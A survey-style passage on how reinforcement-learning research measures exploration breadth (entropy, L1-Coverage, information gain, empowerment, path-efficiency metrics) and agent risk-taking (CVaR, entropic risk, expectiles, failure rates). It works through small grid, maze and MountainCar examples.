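Entropy can be high even when an agent almost never reaches an important state. On a 10 by 10 DeepSea grid, an agent that goes left or right at random visits an effective number of about 36 of the 55 reachable cells, but it reaches the bottom-right corner in only one episode in 512. The corner contributes less than 0.002 to the agent's entropy of 3.58.

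Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, proposed a worst-case measure called L1-Coverage. It scores a mixture of policies p, from which the agent draws one policy at the start of each episode. For each time step, the score is

Ψ(p) = max over π of E_π [ d_π(s, a) / (d_p(s, a) + ε d_π(s, a)) ]

Here d_π(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a at that step, and d_p(s, a) is the same probability for the mixture. The score is determined by the policy whose usual states the mixture covers worst, so lower is better. The small number ε keeps the score from exceeding 1/ε.

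We can calculate the score for DeepSea's last row, leaving out the actions and setting ε to zero. The random agent scores 512 because the policy that always goes right reaches the corner every time, while the random agent reaches it on average once in 512 episodes. A mixture of ten policies, each ending in a different column, reaches each cell of the last row in a tenth of episodes and scores 10.

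L1-Coverage takes the worst case over policies but an average over the states that each policy visits. This matters when some states are almost unreachable. An older measure divides 1 by the probability of the least-visited state, so if no policy can reach some state more than once in a million episodes, every agent scores at least a million. L1-Coverage compares how often a mixture of policies visits each state with how often other policies could reach it. Amortila and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, data from a mixture with a low score is enough to learn a good policy for any later reward.

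#### The MountainCar test

Amortila and colleagues tested the measure in MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They divided position into 12 intervals and velocity into 11, giving 132 states. They compared three methods. The first trained policies to improve L1-Coverage. The second was MaxEnt, an entropy-maximising method that Hazan and colleagues published in 2019. The third chose actions uniformly at random. The first two used the same neural network, learning algorithm and settings, and differed only in the training reward.

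Over ten runs, the L1-Coverage method reached about twice as many states as either alternative, and it was the only one to explore both hills. Yet MaxEnt's visits had slightly higher entropy. Amortila and colleagues conclude that entropy may not be the best proxy for exploration.

For example, an agent that spreads its time evenly over 40 states has an effective number of 40. An agent that visits 80 states but spends 30% of its time in one of them, and the rest evenly in the other 79, has an effective number of only 39. A car that keeps returning to the valley floor to gain speed could produce a similar pattern.

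The evidence is limited to small environments. In the same paper's Pendulum test, with only 64 states, the L1-Coverage method and MaxEnt both reached every state and had similar entropy. L1-Coverage is also hard to measure because it requires finding the worst-covered policy. Amortila and colleagues searched for that policy by training another agent, which may not find the true worst case. Their estimates for the random baseline varied between measurements even though its policy never changed.

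#### Between average and worst-case coverage

Researchers do not have to choose between an average and a worst case. In January 2026, Gu, Mitra and Javidi (2026), in *From Relative Entropy to Minimax*, introduced a family of objectives with a single setting, ρ, that moves between them. The designer first gives each state-action pair a weight μ for its importance. If d is the share of time that the agent spends on a pair, the objective increases with extra visits there at a rate of

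(μ/d)^ρ

A larger ρ therefore puts more pressure on the agent to visit neglected pairs. At ρ = 1, the best policy minimises KL(μ‖d), which is one of the two parts of uniform relative entropy when all weights are equal. At ρ = 2, it minimises the sum of μ²/d, which the paper calls average relative coverage. As ρ grows without limit, it minimises the largest μ/d, so only the most neglected pair matters.

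The choice can reverse a ranking. The table applies these three quantities to four equally important states, with lower scores being better:

| Shares of time | Effective number | ρ = 1 | ρ = 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25, 25, 25, 25% | 4.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 32, 32, 32, 4% | 3.40 | 0.27 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 85, 5, 5, 5% | 1.80 | 0.90 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 97, 1, 1, 1% | 1.18 | 2.08 | 18.8 | 25.0 |

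The agent with shares of 32, 32, 32 and 4% ranks ahead of the one with 85, 5, 5 and 5% by effective number and at ρ = 1 and ρ = 2. It ranks behind in the worst case because it spends 4% of its time in its least-visited state, while the other agent spends 5%.

Gu and colleagues also give an algorithm that approaches the best distribution for a chosen ρ. Its error is roughly proportional to the inverse cube root of the number of steps, so halving the error takes about eight times as many steps. The paper has no experiments, and the algorithm assumes the agent already knows how the environment responds to every action, which an exploring agent usually has yet to learn.

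### Averages that hide narrow episodes

Applying any of the measures above to visits pooled from many episodes can hide narrow behaviour within each episode. For example, one agent might pick one of four states at random at the start of each episode and stay there until the end, while another visits all four equally in every episode. Pooled over many episodes, both agents spend about 25% of their visits in each state and have an effective number of about 4. Within a single episode, the first agent's effective number is 1.

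Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, studied this gap. Most work on state entropy first averages the visitation distribution over all possible episodes and then computes the entropy, H(E[d]). Mutti and colleagues instead compute the entropy of the visits from n actual episodes and then average the result, E[H(dₙ)]. Because entropy is a concave function, the two are related by

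E[H(dₙ)] ≤ H(E[d])

so the usual method can overstate how evenly an agent explores in a limited number of episodes, but never understates it. For the agent that stays in one state, the right-hand side is always 1.39, while the left-hand side is 0 for one episode and 0.52 for two. Ordinary reward has no such gap, because the average of a sum of rewards is the same in either order.

Mutti and colleagues prove that the loss from optimising the usual objective shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. Their bound is

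4LT √(2S ln(4T/δ) / n)

for S states, episodes of T steps and a probability of at least 1 − δ that the bound holds. L limits how quickly the objective can change. Entropy has no such limit when shares are close to zero, so the bound needs shares that stay above some minimum. It is also loose. With L = 1, the cliff grid's 38 cells, episodes of 100 steps and δ = 0.05, it is still about 10 after a million episodes, although entropy on that grid cannot exceed 3.64. The bound shows that the problem fades with more episodes, but not how many are enough.

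The difference matters most when an agent has only one attempt. Mutti and colleagues give the example of a robot that learns in a simulator and then has to perform in a single real episode. A high average over thousands of simulated episodes would not ensure that the robot searches widely in the real one.

#### Exploring with a memory

Exploring evenly within one episode can require memory. Suppose an agent starts at a junction with a dead end on each side, and has time to enter a dead end, return and enter one again. If its policy depends only on its current position, its best option is to choose a side at random each time, and it enters the same dead end twice in half of all episodes. An agent that remembers its first choice can always take the other side. Averaged over episodes, both agents spend half their time at the junction and a quarter in each dead end, so the entropy of the averaged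 visits is the same for both.

*Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (Jain, Lehnert and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that uses such a memory. At each step, the agent predicts its future visits for each possible action and adds them to its visits so far. It then takes the action whose total has the highest entropy.

In one example, an agent starts in the top-left corner of a 4 by 4 grid and moves right twice and then down. If it moves right again, it reaches a new cell but must later revisit one to cover the whole grid. If it moves left, it also reaches a new cell, and it can visit all 16 cells exactly once, using 15 moves in total. A simple preference for new cells therefore cannot distinguish the two moves.

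Jain and colleagues' formal objective still takes the entropy of the visit shares averaged over episodes. This equals the entropy of a single episode only if the shares are the same in every episode, as when neither the agent nor the environment behaves randomly. They also cite a proof that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

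## Does visiting more states mean learning more?

The case for wide exploration is that an agent cannot learn about states it never reaches, and that broad data stay useful when the goal changes, as in Amortila and colleagues' result on L1-Coverage.

Each visit takes time, and the agent learns nothing from some visits. Whether visiting more states helps also depends on what the agent is supposed to learn, which may be the layout of its environment or only a good route to the reward.

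### Learning a maze and reaching its reward

*Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of learning in one maze. The maze is a tree of 127 nodes, in which each path splits in two until it reaches one of 64 dead ends. One dead end holds the reward. The agent trains a model to predict the next node and whether there is a reward there.

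While exploring, the agent favours moves it expects to reduce its model's uncertainty. At each exploratory step, it switches to reward-seeking with probability p. Once it switches, it heads for the predicted reward until it gets there, and it must then explore for seven steps before it can switch again.

Agents with a lower p learned the maze's structure faster and predicted moves more accurately, but they did not reach the reward fastest. The time to reward was shortest when p was about 0.025 to 0.05, or an average of 20 to 40 exploratory steps before each switch. Agents that only explored had no tendency to return to the reward, and agents that switched too often relied on a poor map of the reward's location.

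The switching rule may exaggerate the second problem. An agent with a wrong map keeps following it until it happens to reach the reward, so it cannot go back to exploring when the map fails.

Shilova and colleagues also trained the model on the recorded paths of thirsty mice in a maze of the same shape. The model formed a more orderly internal map when trained on paths from mice that spread their visits more evenly. Nobody controlled how much each mouse explored, so this is only a correlation, and it concerns the model's map, not recordings from the mice's brains.

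### Four bonuses in MiniGrid

The agents in the maze differed in how often they explored. Kayal and colleagues instead varied what agents earned for exploring, using four exploration bonuses:

- **State Count** pays the usual count bonus, using SimHash codes for images.
- **Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM)** pays for errors in predicting the results of the agent's own actions.
- **Max Entropy** pays for policy entropy, so it favours varied actions over varied states.
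- **DIAYN** pays for behaviours that are easy to tell apart.

Each agent trained for 40 million steps on four tasks, with five runs per task. The tasks were to cross an empty room, find a key and open a door (DoorKey), search four rooms, and open two doors in the right order. The agent saw only nearby cells, either as compact codes or as a colour image.

| Bonus | Return with compact codes | Return with images |
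|---|---|---|
| State Count | Best on all four tasks | Poor on most tasks |
| ICM | Good, but slower to learn | Poor outside the empty room |
| Max Entropy | Good except on DoorKey, with some failed runs | Slightly ahead on DoorKey and the four rooms |
| DIAYN | Generally worst | Generally worst |

With compact codes, State Count spread its visits most evenly over the grid and learned fastest. Its policy entropy fell quickly as it settled on a good route, so exploring widely early in training did not leave the agent acting randomly at the end.

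Unlike SimHash, Max Entropy does not require deciding which images show the same situation, which may be why it suffered less from the switch to images. However, Kayal and colleagues kept the settings they had chosen for compact codes, so better tuning might narrow the gap. They also used a smaller DoorKey grid for images (8 by 8 instead of 16 by 16), so the failures with images happened on an easier map.

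DIAYN is the clearest case of breadth without learning. It had high coverage with compact codes but never reached the goal on DoorKey during 25 million steps of practice without a task reward. Kayal and colleagues suggest that it returned to states that were easy to distinguish, whether or not they helped with the task. It then had only 15 million steps to learn from the task reward, compared with 40 million for the other methods, which may explain part of its low return. In the four rooms, DIAYN found the goal sooner than any other method during the same practice phase.

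The time to the first reward can also be misleading. On DoorKey, Max Entropy first found the reward sooner than ICM, but took longer to find it a third time. In the empty room, agents without any bonus found the goal after about 15,000 steps on average, compared with 18,000 for agents with State Count. This difference is smaller than the variation between runs, but there is no sign that State Count helped on a task that random movement already solves.

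### When breadth and return move in opposite directions

In robot control, agents often explore by adding random noise to each action. Gaussian noise is independent from one step to the next. Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise tends to push in the same direction for several steps, so it usually carries the agent farther.

*How does the type of exploration-noise affect returns and exploration* (Hollenstein, Saveriano and colleagues, 2021) tested noise without any learning, running each setting 50 times for 100,000 steps. In the pendulum swing-up task, noise that covered more states also produced higher returns, because the pendulum must build up energy. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, wider coverage was associated with lower returns. In MountainCar, the two noise types reached similar coverage, but Gaussian noise incurred a much larger penalty for using force.

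Hollenstein, Auddy and colleagues (2022), in *Action Noise in Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, then trained agents in 14,400 runs. They varied the type and size of the action noise and whether it shrank during training, and measured coverage by uniform relative entropy. The table gives the rank correlation between coverage and the learned policy's return, averaged over training. A value of 1 means wider coverage always went with a higher return, and −1 means it always went with a lower one.

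| Task | Constant noise | Constant and shrinking noise together |
|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Pendulum swing-up | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.15 | −0.35 |
| Half-Cheetah (running robot) | −0.28 | −0.58 |
| Walker2D (walking robot) | −0.44 | −0.66 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | −0.88 | −0.87 |

Differences in how the tasks give reward explain much of this pattern. In MountainCar, using force reduces the agent's reward, and the agent gains reward only by reaching the top of the hill. An agent that does nothing scores zero, which is higher than one that tries and fails, so the agent has to explore widely to discover the goal. A walking robot earns reward with every successful stride, so it can improve by making small changes to what already works.

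The sign of the correlation between coverage and return can also depend on how much the agent has learned. In the pendulum task, coverage and the return earned while exploring rose together for purely random agents, but their correlation was −0.88 for agents training with constant noise. This is probably because a pendulum at rest needs large pushes to start swinging, while the same pushes knock over one that the agent has learned to balance.

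These correlations do not isolate the effect of breadth, because more noise usually widens coverage but also makes the agent perform worse while it collects data. In Reacher, coverage had a correlation of −0.96 with the return earned during exploration, so poor data could account for much of the damage. Averaging performance over all of training also penalises an agent that explores first and does well later. In four of the six tasks, shrinking the noise over time gave better results than keeping it constant.

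### The path from the first policy to the last

Coverage and return don't measure how directly the agent's policy improved. *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (Nkhumise, Basu and colleagues, 2024) treats training as a path through visitation distributions. The k-th policy has a visitation distribution v_k over states and actions, and each update moves the agent from v_k to v_(k+1).

The Wasserstein distance W measures the size of each move. If we picture each distribution as a pile of sand, W is the smallest possible total of sand moved times distance travelled when turning one pile into the other.

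Effort of Sequential Learning (ESL) compares the length of the whole path with the direct distance from the first policy to the last:

ESL = Σ W(v_k, v_(k+1)) / W(v₀, v_N)

where policy N, the last one, should be optimal. The lowest possible value is 1, for an agent that goes straight there. Optimal Movement Ratio (OMR) is the share of the path that brought the agent closer to the optimal policy:

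OMR = Σ W(v_k, v_(k+1)) over updates that reduce the distance to v_N, divided by Σ W(v_k, v_(k+1)) over all updates

Suppose an environment has two cells one step apart, and the optimal policy spends all its time in the right-hand one. Leaving out the actions, an agent passes through three policies:

| Policy | Share of time on the right | Length of the update | Distance to optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
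| First | 40% | – | 0.6 |
| Second | 20% | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Third | 100% | 0.8 | 0 |

The path has length 1.0 and the direct distance is 0.6, so ESL is 1.67. Only the update of length 0.8 brought the agent closer, so OMR is 0.8.

Nkhumise and colleagues tested several algorithms on a 5 by 5 grid, with 40 runs each. These are the averages for four of them on a version with no randomness and frequent rewards:

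| Algorithm | ESL | OMR | Updates needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with only random actions | 6.3 | 0.61 | 672 |
| SAC, which rewards policy entropy | 9.3 | 0.58 | 1,480 |
| PSRL, a form of posterior sampling | 23.2 | 0.52 | 34 |
| UCRL2, which seeks out uncertain actions | 47.2 | 0.49 | 61 |

UCRL2 spread its visits more uniformly than the other algorithms but took the most roundabout path, so its breadth was wasteful by ESL. Yet it needed only 61 updates, while Q-learning with random actions, which had the lowest ESL, needed 672. ESL measures how roundabout the policy's path was, not how long learning took. The number of updates doesn't measure experience, because algorithms can collect different amounts of data between updates.

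The ranking also changed with the task. SAC took the more direct path on the original version, but when Nkhumise and colleagues made the moves on the grid random, PSRL had the lowest ESL, at 55, while SAC's rose to 445.

Both measures need the optimal policy, or a final policy close to it. If training in the two-cell example had stopped at the second policy and a researcher had treated that as optimal, ESL and OMR would both be a perfect 1, although the agent had become worse. Nkhumise and colleagues prove that the relative error in ESL is at most

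2W(v_N, v*) / W(v₀, v_N)

where v* belongs to the true optimum. This is reassuring when the agent finishes near the optimum. For the agent that stopped early, the bound is 8, or 800%, which rules out almost nothing.

### Information gain and empowerment

Another approach is to measure what the agent finds out. Suppose an agent has a list of possible worlds and gives world w a probability q(w) before an observation and p(w) after it. Its information gain is

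Σ p(w) log₂ [p(w)/q(w)]

in bits. On average, this equals the fall in the entropy of the agent's beliefs.

In the slippery cliff grid, information gain differs from visit counts. An agent that thinks fall rates of 2% and 8% are equally likely lacks one bit of information about the true rate. A single move above the cliff provides about 0.015 bits on average, even if the agent has been in that cell a hundred times. A first visit to a cell whose behaviour the agent already knows raises coverage but provides no information.

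Empowerment measures control. For a single step, it is

max over p(a) of I(S′; A)

where A is the action, S′ the next state and I the mutual information, the number of bits that one reveals about the other. The maximum is over all ways of choosing actions at random. If nothing is random, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in one move.

On the ordinary cliff grid, the top-left corner has an empowerment of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, because moving up and moving left both leave the agent where it is. A cell directly above the cliff has the full 2 bits in Gymnasium's version, because stepping down sends the agent to a fourth place, the start, and empowerment counts a fall the same as a useful move.

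### The alarm environment

An agent can earn a large exploration bonus while missing the one observation that matters. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, construct a case in which this is the best way to maximise several common bonuses. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent interacts with it as follows:

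1. At startup, the agent chooses to inspect the machine or to play with its display. It cannot change this choice later.
2. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, along with a random colour. The display then stays off.
3. If the agent plays, it first sees a random digit and colour that reveal nothing about the alarm. The display stays on, and from then on the agent's buttons set the digit while chance sets the colour.
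4. Display readings alternate with alarm readings. Every agent sees the alarm readings, whichever choice it made.

The agent already knows how the display works, so playing with it teaches the agent nothing, but it does produce more varied observations. The four possible observations are the pairs of digit and colour. Suppose the bonus for an observation is 1/√(N + 1), where N is how many times the agent has seen it before. Over 100 steps in which the alarm never rings, we calculate that an inspecting agent earns a total bonus of about 19, because it sees almost only zeros, while an agent that keeps pressing the button for the rarer digit earns about 30. Viteri and colleagues prove that for any run of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the expected bonus skips the inspection.

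The measures of breadth from earlier sections would, like the bonus, score the playing agent higher. It sees an effective number of about 2.8 observations, compared with about 1 for the inspecting agent.

#### Can one history reproduce another?

Viteri and colleagues instead compare policies by whether the history of actions and observations that one collects can be converted into the history that another would have collected in the same world. The conversion may use random numbers, but it must follow the same rule in every possible world. Policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a long enough history from A can reproduce any fixed length of history from B as accurately as we like. If this holds but the reverse does not, A explores strictly better.

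Inspection passes this test against every alternative. We can reproduce the history of an agent that played by copying the alarm readings and generating the display readings with coin flips, using the known rule.

The reverse fails because an agent that skipped the inspection cannot reliably infer its result. Suppose the alarm has been silent for a thousand readings. The agent's history is the same whether the alarm never rings or rings on the next reading, but the inspection would have given different results in those two cases. Any rule for filling in the missing result must treat both cases alike, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them.

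If the agent inspects with probability s, its history contains the answer with probability s. The rest of the time, the best rule is to guess, which is wrong half the time. The error is therefore

(1 − s)/2

which is 0 for an agent that always inspects, 0.1 for one that inspects 80% of the time and 0.5 for one that never does. Waiting longer does not reduce it.

#### Which rewards pass

The table shows the error that remains under policies that maximise each reward. The last two rows come from smaller environments in which one action reveals an unknown fact, so their errors cannot be compared with those in the other rows.

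| Reward | What the best policies do | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Rare observations, over 64 or more steps | Never inspect | 1/2 |
| Surprising observations, discounted | Never inspect | 1/2 |
| Empowerment, discounted or averaged over time | Never inspect | 1/2 |
| Information gain, discounted or over a fixed number of steps | Always inspect | 0 |
| Information gain, total over unlimited time | All policies tie | 0 to 1/2 |
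| State entropy | Stay in a random but uninformative state | 1/2 |
| DIAYN | Check the fact at most half the time | 1/4 to 1/2 |

Surprise fails because the random colour is never fully predictable. Empowerment fails because inspecting gives up control of the digit.

Information gain favours inspection only because it gives more weight to information gained sooner or counts only information gained within a time limit. In the paper, the agent initially assigns a probability of 1/2 to the alarm never ringing, 1/4 to it ringing at the first reading, 1/8 at the second and so on, which amounts to two bits of uncertainty. Inspection removes one bit at once, and watching removes the other. An agent that skips the inspection eventually gains the same two bits by watching.

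This also shows how strict the criterion is. After ten silent readings, the agent that played would put the chance of a later ring at only 1 in 1,025, so by its own beliefs it has learned nearly everything. Its error stays at 1/2 because the criterion uses the worst possible world, in which the alarm rings just after the agent stops watching. Someone who trusts the starting probabilities would judge that the agent did learn, but late.

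Even a reward for changing beliefs can favour learning less if the learning is spread over more steps. Suppose an agent can either learn four unknown bits at once or learn only three of them, one at a time. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second. But a reward that adds up the absolute changes in the probabilities of the 16 possible combinations is 1.875 for the first option and 3 for the second.

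Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain rewards every strict improvement in exploration when there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. This is hard to apply because the agent needs a list of possible worlds and must update its beliefs correctly, which is rarely feasible with images or robots. Their results also concern policies that maximise each reward exactly, but an agent in training might inspect the machine by accident and learn from it.

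### Children, adults and agents in Crafter

In *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025) used entropy, information gain and empowerment to study people. Twenty-six children aged 8 to 12 and 24 adults played Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players gather materials, make tools and try to survive. Each person had up to 20 minutes, with no stated goal or visible score. The researchers judged progress by the share of achievements, such as making a pickaxe, that each player unlocked and by how much of the map the player visited.

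In this 2025 preprint, people with higher entropy and empowerment unlocked more achievements, while information gain had no consistent relationship with progress. *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2026), a later version, appeared in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in November 2026. According to a summary by the research index Frontier, it reports positive correlations for all three measures in both children and adults. In children, the correlation with information gain was weaker than the other two.

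The weaker link is consistent with the result from the alarm environment because the preprint's "information gain" is a different quantity, closer to a count bonus than to a change in beliefs. It uses ln(1 + N), where N is the number of times a player has tried an action in a given state. The first try adds 0.69 and the hundredth adds 0.01, whatever the player finds out. Lidayan and colleagues note that someone can score well by trying many actions that have no effect.

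The correlation with empowerment also needs careful interpretation, because some of it follows from how the researchers defined their measures. They added up empowerment over all states, treated untried actions as giving no control, and included the player's inventory in the state. Making a new tool counts as an achievement, and it also tends to raise total empowerment by creating new states and new ways to act.

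Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that seeking new states may be more useful early in exploration, and seeking control more useful later. They did not test this by training an agent to switch from one to the other.

The researchers trained agents on fixed rewards for a million steps each. Adults did better than the agents with exploration bonuses on every measure of progress, and the agents needed over 100 times as many steps as people to reach similar performance. An agent rewarded for the game's achievements also beat the agents with exploration bonuses on most of these measures. One of the bonus agents, APT, received its bonus for state entropy in a learned summary of the game, but it ended with lower entropy than the other trained agents when the researchers used their own definition of a state.

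## How is an agent's risk-taking measured?

Risk-taking has to be measured separately from exploration breadth. The term can mean the risk a designer trains an agent to accept, the risk reflected in the agent's choices, or the resulting harm.

An agent's objective, choices and outcomes can show different levels of risk-taking. Suppose a designer trains an agent to avoid bad outcomes, but the agent has never slipped and so does not know that it can fall. It takes a route along the edge and reaches the goal by luck. Its objective is cautious and its choice is risky, but no harm results.

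### Four measures of risk

Suppose each of the ten moves above the cliff on the slippery grid has a 0.01 probability of causing a fall, and the penalty F is 15. If we ignore the steps that an early fall saves, an agent on the edge route has a 9.6% chance of a return of −28 and otherwise gets −13. The 15-move route always gives −15.

| Measure | Edge route | 15-move route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
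| Mean | −14.4 | −15 | Edge |
| Standard deviation | 4.4 | 0 | 15-move |
| CVaR, worst 5% | −28 | −15 | 15-move |
| Entropic risk, β = −0.2 | −18.2 | −15 | 15-move |
| Expectile, α = 0.05 | −23.0 | −15 | 15-move |

A risk-neutral agent maximises the mean return, so it takes the path along the edge. Agents that maximise CVaR or the entropic value at these settings take the detour.

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the standard deviation is its square root. Low variance alone is a poor goal, because a route that always ends in a fall has zero variance. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that values an option at its mean plus β times its variance. A negative β makes the agent risk-averse. The edge route's variance is 19.5, so any β below about −0.03 makes this agent take the detour. Variance also doesn't distinguish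 good surprises from bad ones. The edge route's variance would be the same if the 9.6% event were a bonus of 15 instead of a penalty.

CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Value at risk (VaR) is the return at the boundary of that fraction, and it can miss a disaster entirely. The edge route's VaR is −28 at 5%. At 10% it rises to −13, better than the detour's, because falls make up only 9.6% of trips. CVaR at 10% is still −27.3 because it includes the falls. An agent that maximises CVaR takes the detour for any α below about 72%.

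The entropic risk measure of a return R is

(1/β) ln E[exp(βR)]

A negative β gives low returns more weight. At β = −0.2, a return of −28 has about 20 times the weight of −13. The measure approaches the mean return as β approaches zero, and the worst possible return as β becomes very negative. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, point out that β is hard to interpret and that its effect depends on the units of reward. If we divided every reward on the grid by ten, an agent with β = −0.2 would switch to the edge. The sign convention also varies between papers. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a positive β means risk aversion.

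The expectile is the value y at which weighted shortfalls and gains balance:

(1 − α) E[max(y − R, 0)] = α E[max(R − y, 0)]

At α = 0.5, the expectile equals the mean. At α = 0.05, a point of shortfall counts 19 times as much as a point of gain. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (Luo and Delage, 2026) uses an equivalent definition based on squared errors, which lets an agent learn the expectile from one observed move at a time. Rescaling the rewards does not change which route an agent prefers under CVaR or the expectile.

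#### When one policy is safer at every threshold

Two policies can have almost the same average return but very different risks. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Expectations*, tuned a slippery cliff grid so that a short route and a detour had similar average returns. They trained one agent with REINFORCE, a standard method, and another with a method that penalises low returns. The agents' average returns were 0.484 and 0.479, but the REINFORCE agent fell off the cliff more often.

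One method uses second-order stochastic dominance, which compares policies without requiring a choice of risk setting. For each threshold η, we calculate the average shortfall of the return R below η, E[max(η − R, 0)]. If one policy's shortfall is never larger than another's, and is smaller for at least one threshold, every agent that values higher returns and dislikes spread should prefer the first policy.

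Many pairs have no such ranking. On our grid, the average shortfall below −15 is 1.24 for the edge route and zero for the detour, but the average shortfall below −13 is 1.43 for the edge route and 2 for the detour. So the better route depends on the agent's risk appetite.

### Learning the whole spread of returns

An agent that stores only Q(s, a) knows the mean return of each action but not its spread. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent instead estimates the full distribution of returns, Z(s, a). Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give the rule that links one step to the next:

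Z(s, a) = R(s, a) + γZ(s′, a′)

Here R(s, a) is the immediate reward, and the equals sign means that both sides have the same distribution. After each move, the agent takes its estimated distribution for the next state, multiplies the returns by γ and adds the reward just received. It then adjusts its estimate for the state it just left toward the result. On the cliff grid, repeated updates bring the chance of a fall into the estimates for earlier and earlier cells. The estimate for the last cell above the cliff comes to include a 1% chance of a fall, the one before it about 2%, and so on back to 9.6% at the start.

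The agent can then calculate a risk measure from the distribution. Théate and Ernst's agent chooses the action with the highest weighted average of the mean and a tail measure such as CVaR. With CVaR at 5%, an agent on our grid takes the detour even if the tail measure gets only 5% of the weight.

The stored distribution can still miss rare events. Suppose an agent represents each distribution by 20 values, one at the middle of each 5% slice, so the lowest value marks the 2.5% point. A single move above the cliff has only a 1% chance of a fall, so the fall does not appear among the 20 values for the last cell. An agent that updates its estimates one step at a time then has no fall to pass back to earlier cells, and it will conclude that the edge always gives −13. It would need more than 50 values to register the fall.

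### Risk over an episode and risk at every step

The figures in the table apply each measure once, to the return of a whole episode. This is static risk. Dynamic risk applies a measure ρ at every step, to the reward plus the risk-adjusted value of everything that follows:

ρ(r₀ + γρ(r₁ + γρ(r₂ + …)))

Suppose an agent flips two coins, one per step, and loses 10 points for each tails. Whole-episode CVaR at 50% is the average score in the worst half of games. In those games the agent loses 20 or 10 points equally often, so the CVaR is −15. Per-step CVaR takes the worst half of outcomes at each step, which is a loss of 10, so it totals −20 over the two steps. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes this as compounding the risk of poor outcomes.

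*ACREL* (Godbout, Raparthy and colleagues, 2021) describes a game that helps to explain the difference. An adversary changes the chances of what happens next to lower the agent's return, but it cannot make any sequence of events more than 1/α times as likely as before. The agent's average return against the best adversary equals its whole-episode CVaR. At α = 5% the limit is 20 times, so the adversary can raise the chance of a fall on the edge route from 9.6% to 100%, which gives an average return of −28. At α = 50% it can only double the chance, which gives an average return of −15.9.

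Per-step CVaR gives the adversary a new limit for each move. At α = 5%, the adversary can raise the chance of a fall on each move from 1% to at most 20%. The agent then survives all ten moves 11% of the time, and the value of the edge route is −26.4. Per-step risk is therefore less pessimistic than whole-episode risk on the cliff grid, although it is more pessimistic with the coins.

The entropic measure avoids this problem when rewards are not discounted. It gives −18.2 for the edge whether we apply it once or at every step. Marthe and colleagues cite proofs that, among measures of this kind, only the entropic measure and the mean can be optimised exactly by working backward one step at a time.

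Whole-episode CVaR is easier to interpret but harder to optimise, because the best policy may need to take into account the rewards earned so far. CVaR at 5% depends only on the worst 5% of returns, so an agent that has already earned enough to stay out of that group can take risks freely, while an agent in the same state that has earned less has to be careful. Optimising per-step risk doesn't require tracking past rewards, but *Is Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Properly Resolved?* (2023) calls it more short-sighted and notes that finance and medicine mostly evaluate whole-episode risk.

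Optimising per-step risk can make whole-episode risk worse. Marthe and colleagues tested this in a simulated shop that orders stock over ten periods. Whole-episode CVaR at 5% was 30.0 for a policy that optimised per-step risk, 31.5 for a risk-neutral policy and 32.5 for the best of the policies that optimised entropic risk. The per-step policy therefore did worse in its worst episodes than the policy that ignored risk.

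A similar problem can arise with distributional agents. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) warns that applying a fixed risk measure to an agent's learned distribution at each step optimises neither kind of risk. A report that an agent "maximises CVaR" therefore needs to specify the level and whether CVaR applies to the episode or to each step.

### Which path does the agent take?

Researchers also check what the agent does, since an objective only describes what the designer wanted. In the simplest test, the agent chooses between a short, risky path and a longer, safe one, and researchers record how often it takes the safe one.

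Luo and Delage built two such tests. In their maze, the agent loses 1 point per step, and the shortest path crosses a cell whose reward varies between −20 and 20 but averages −1. In their cliff grid, a fall loses the agent 100 points and ends the episode. An agent moving sideways directly above the cliff has a 20% chance of sliding into it, and in some cells one row higher, the agent has a 10% chance of sliding down to the row above the cliff. The middle row has the best average return, while a longer path avoids the slippery cells.

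The researchers sampled ten runs at each evaluation during training and repeated the training with ten random seeds. Three risk-averse methods, two using the expectile and one using CVaR, learned to take the safe path in both tests. The two methods that reused old experience learned this path faster than the one that did not.

Tasks without separate paths need another measure. In a lunar-landing task, Luo and Delage added random rewards averaging zero to the right half of the screen and recorded how much time the agent spent on the left. Their CVaR agent clearly preferred the left but performed slightly worse than a risk-neutral agent. They also estimated whole-episode CVaR at 20% by averaging the three worst of 15 episodes, so one unlucky landing could change the result considerably.

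#### Failure rates

The failure rate is the share of runs that end in a specified harm. It is easy to understand, but it depends on the environment as well as the agent. In a cliff grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction, Marthe and colleagues calculated that a risk-neutral policy would fall in 4.5% of runs and the safest possible policy in 3.7%. The risk-neutral policy's choices therefore accounted for only 0.8 percentage points of its failure rate, and the random moves made the rest unavoidable.

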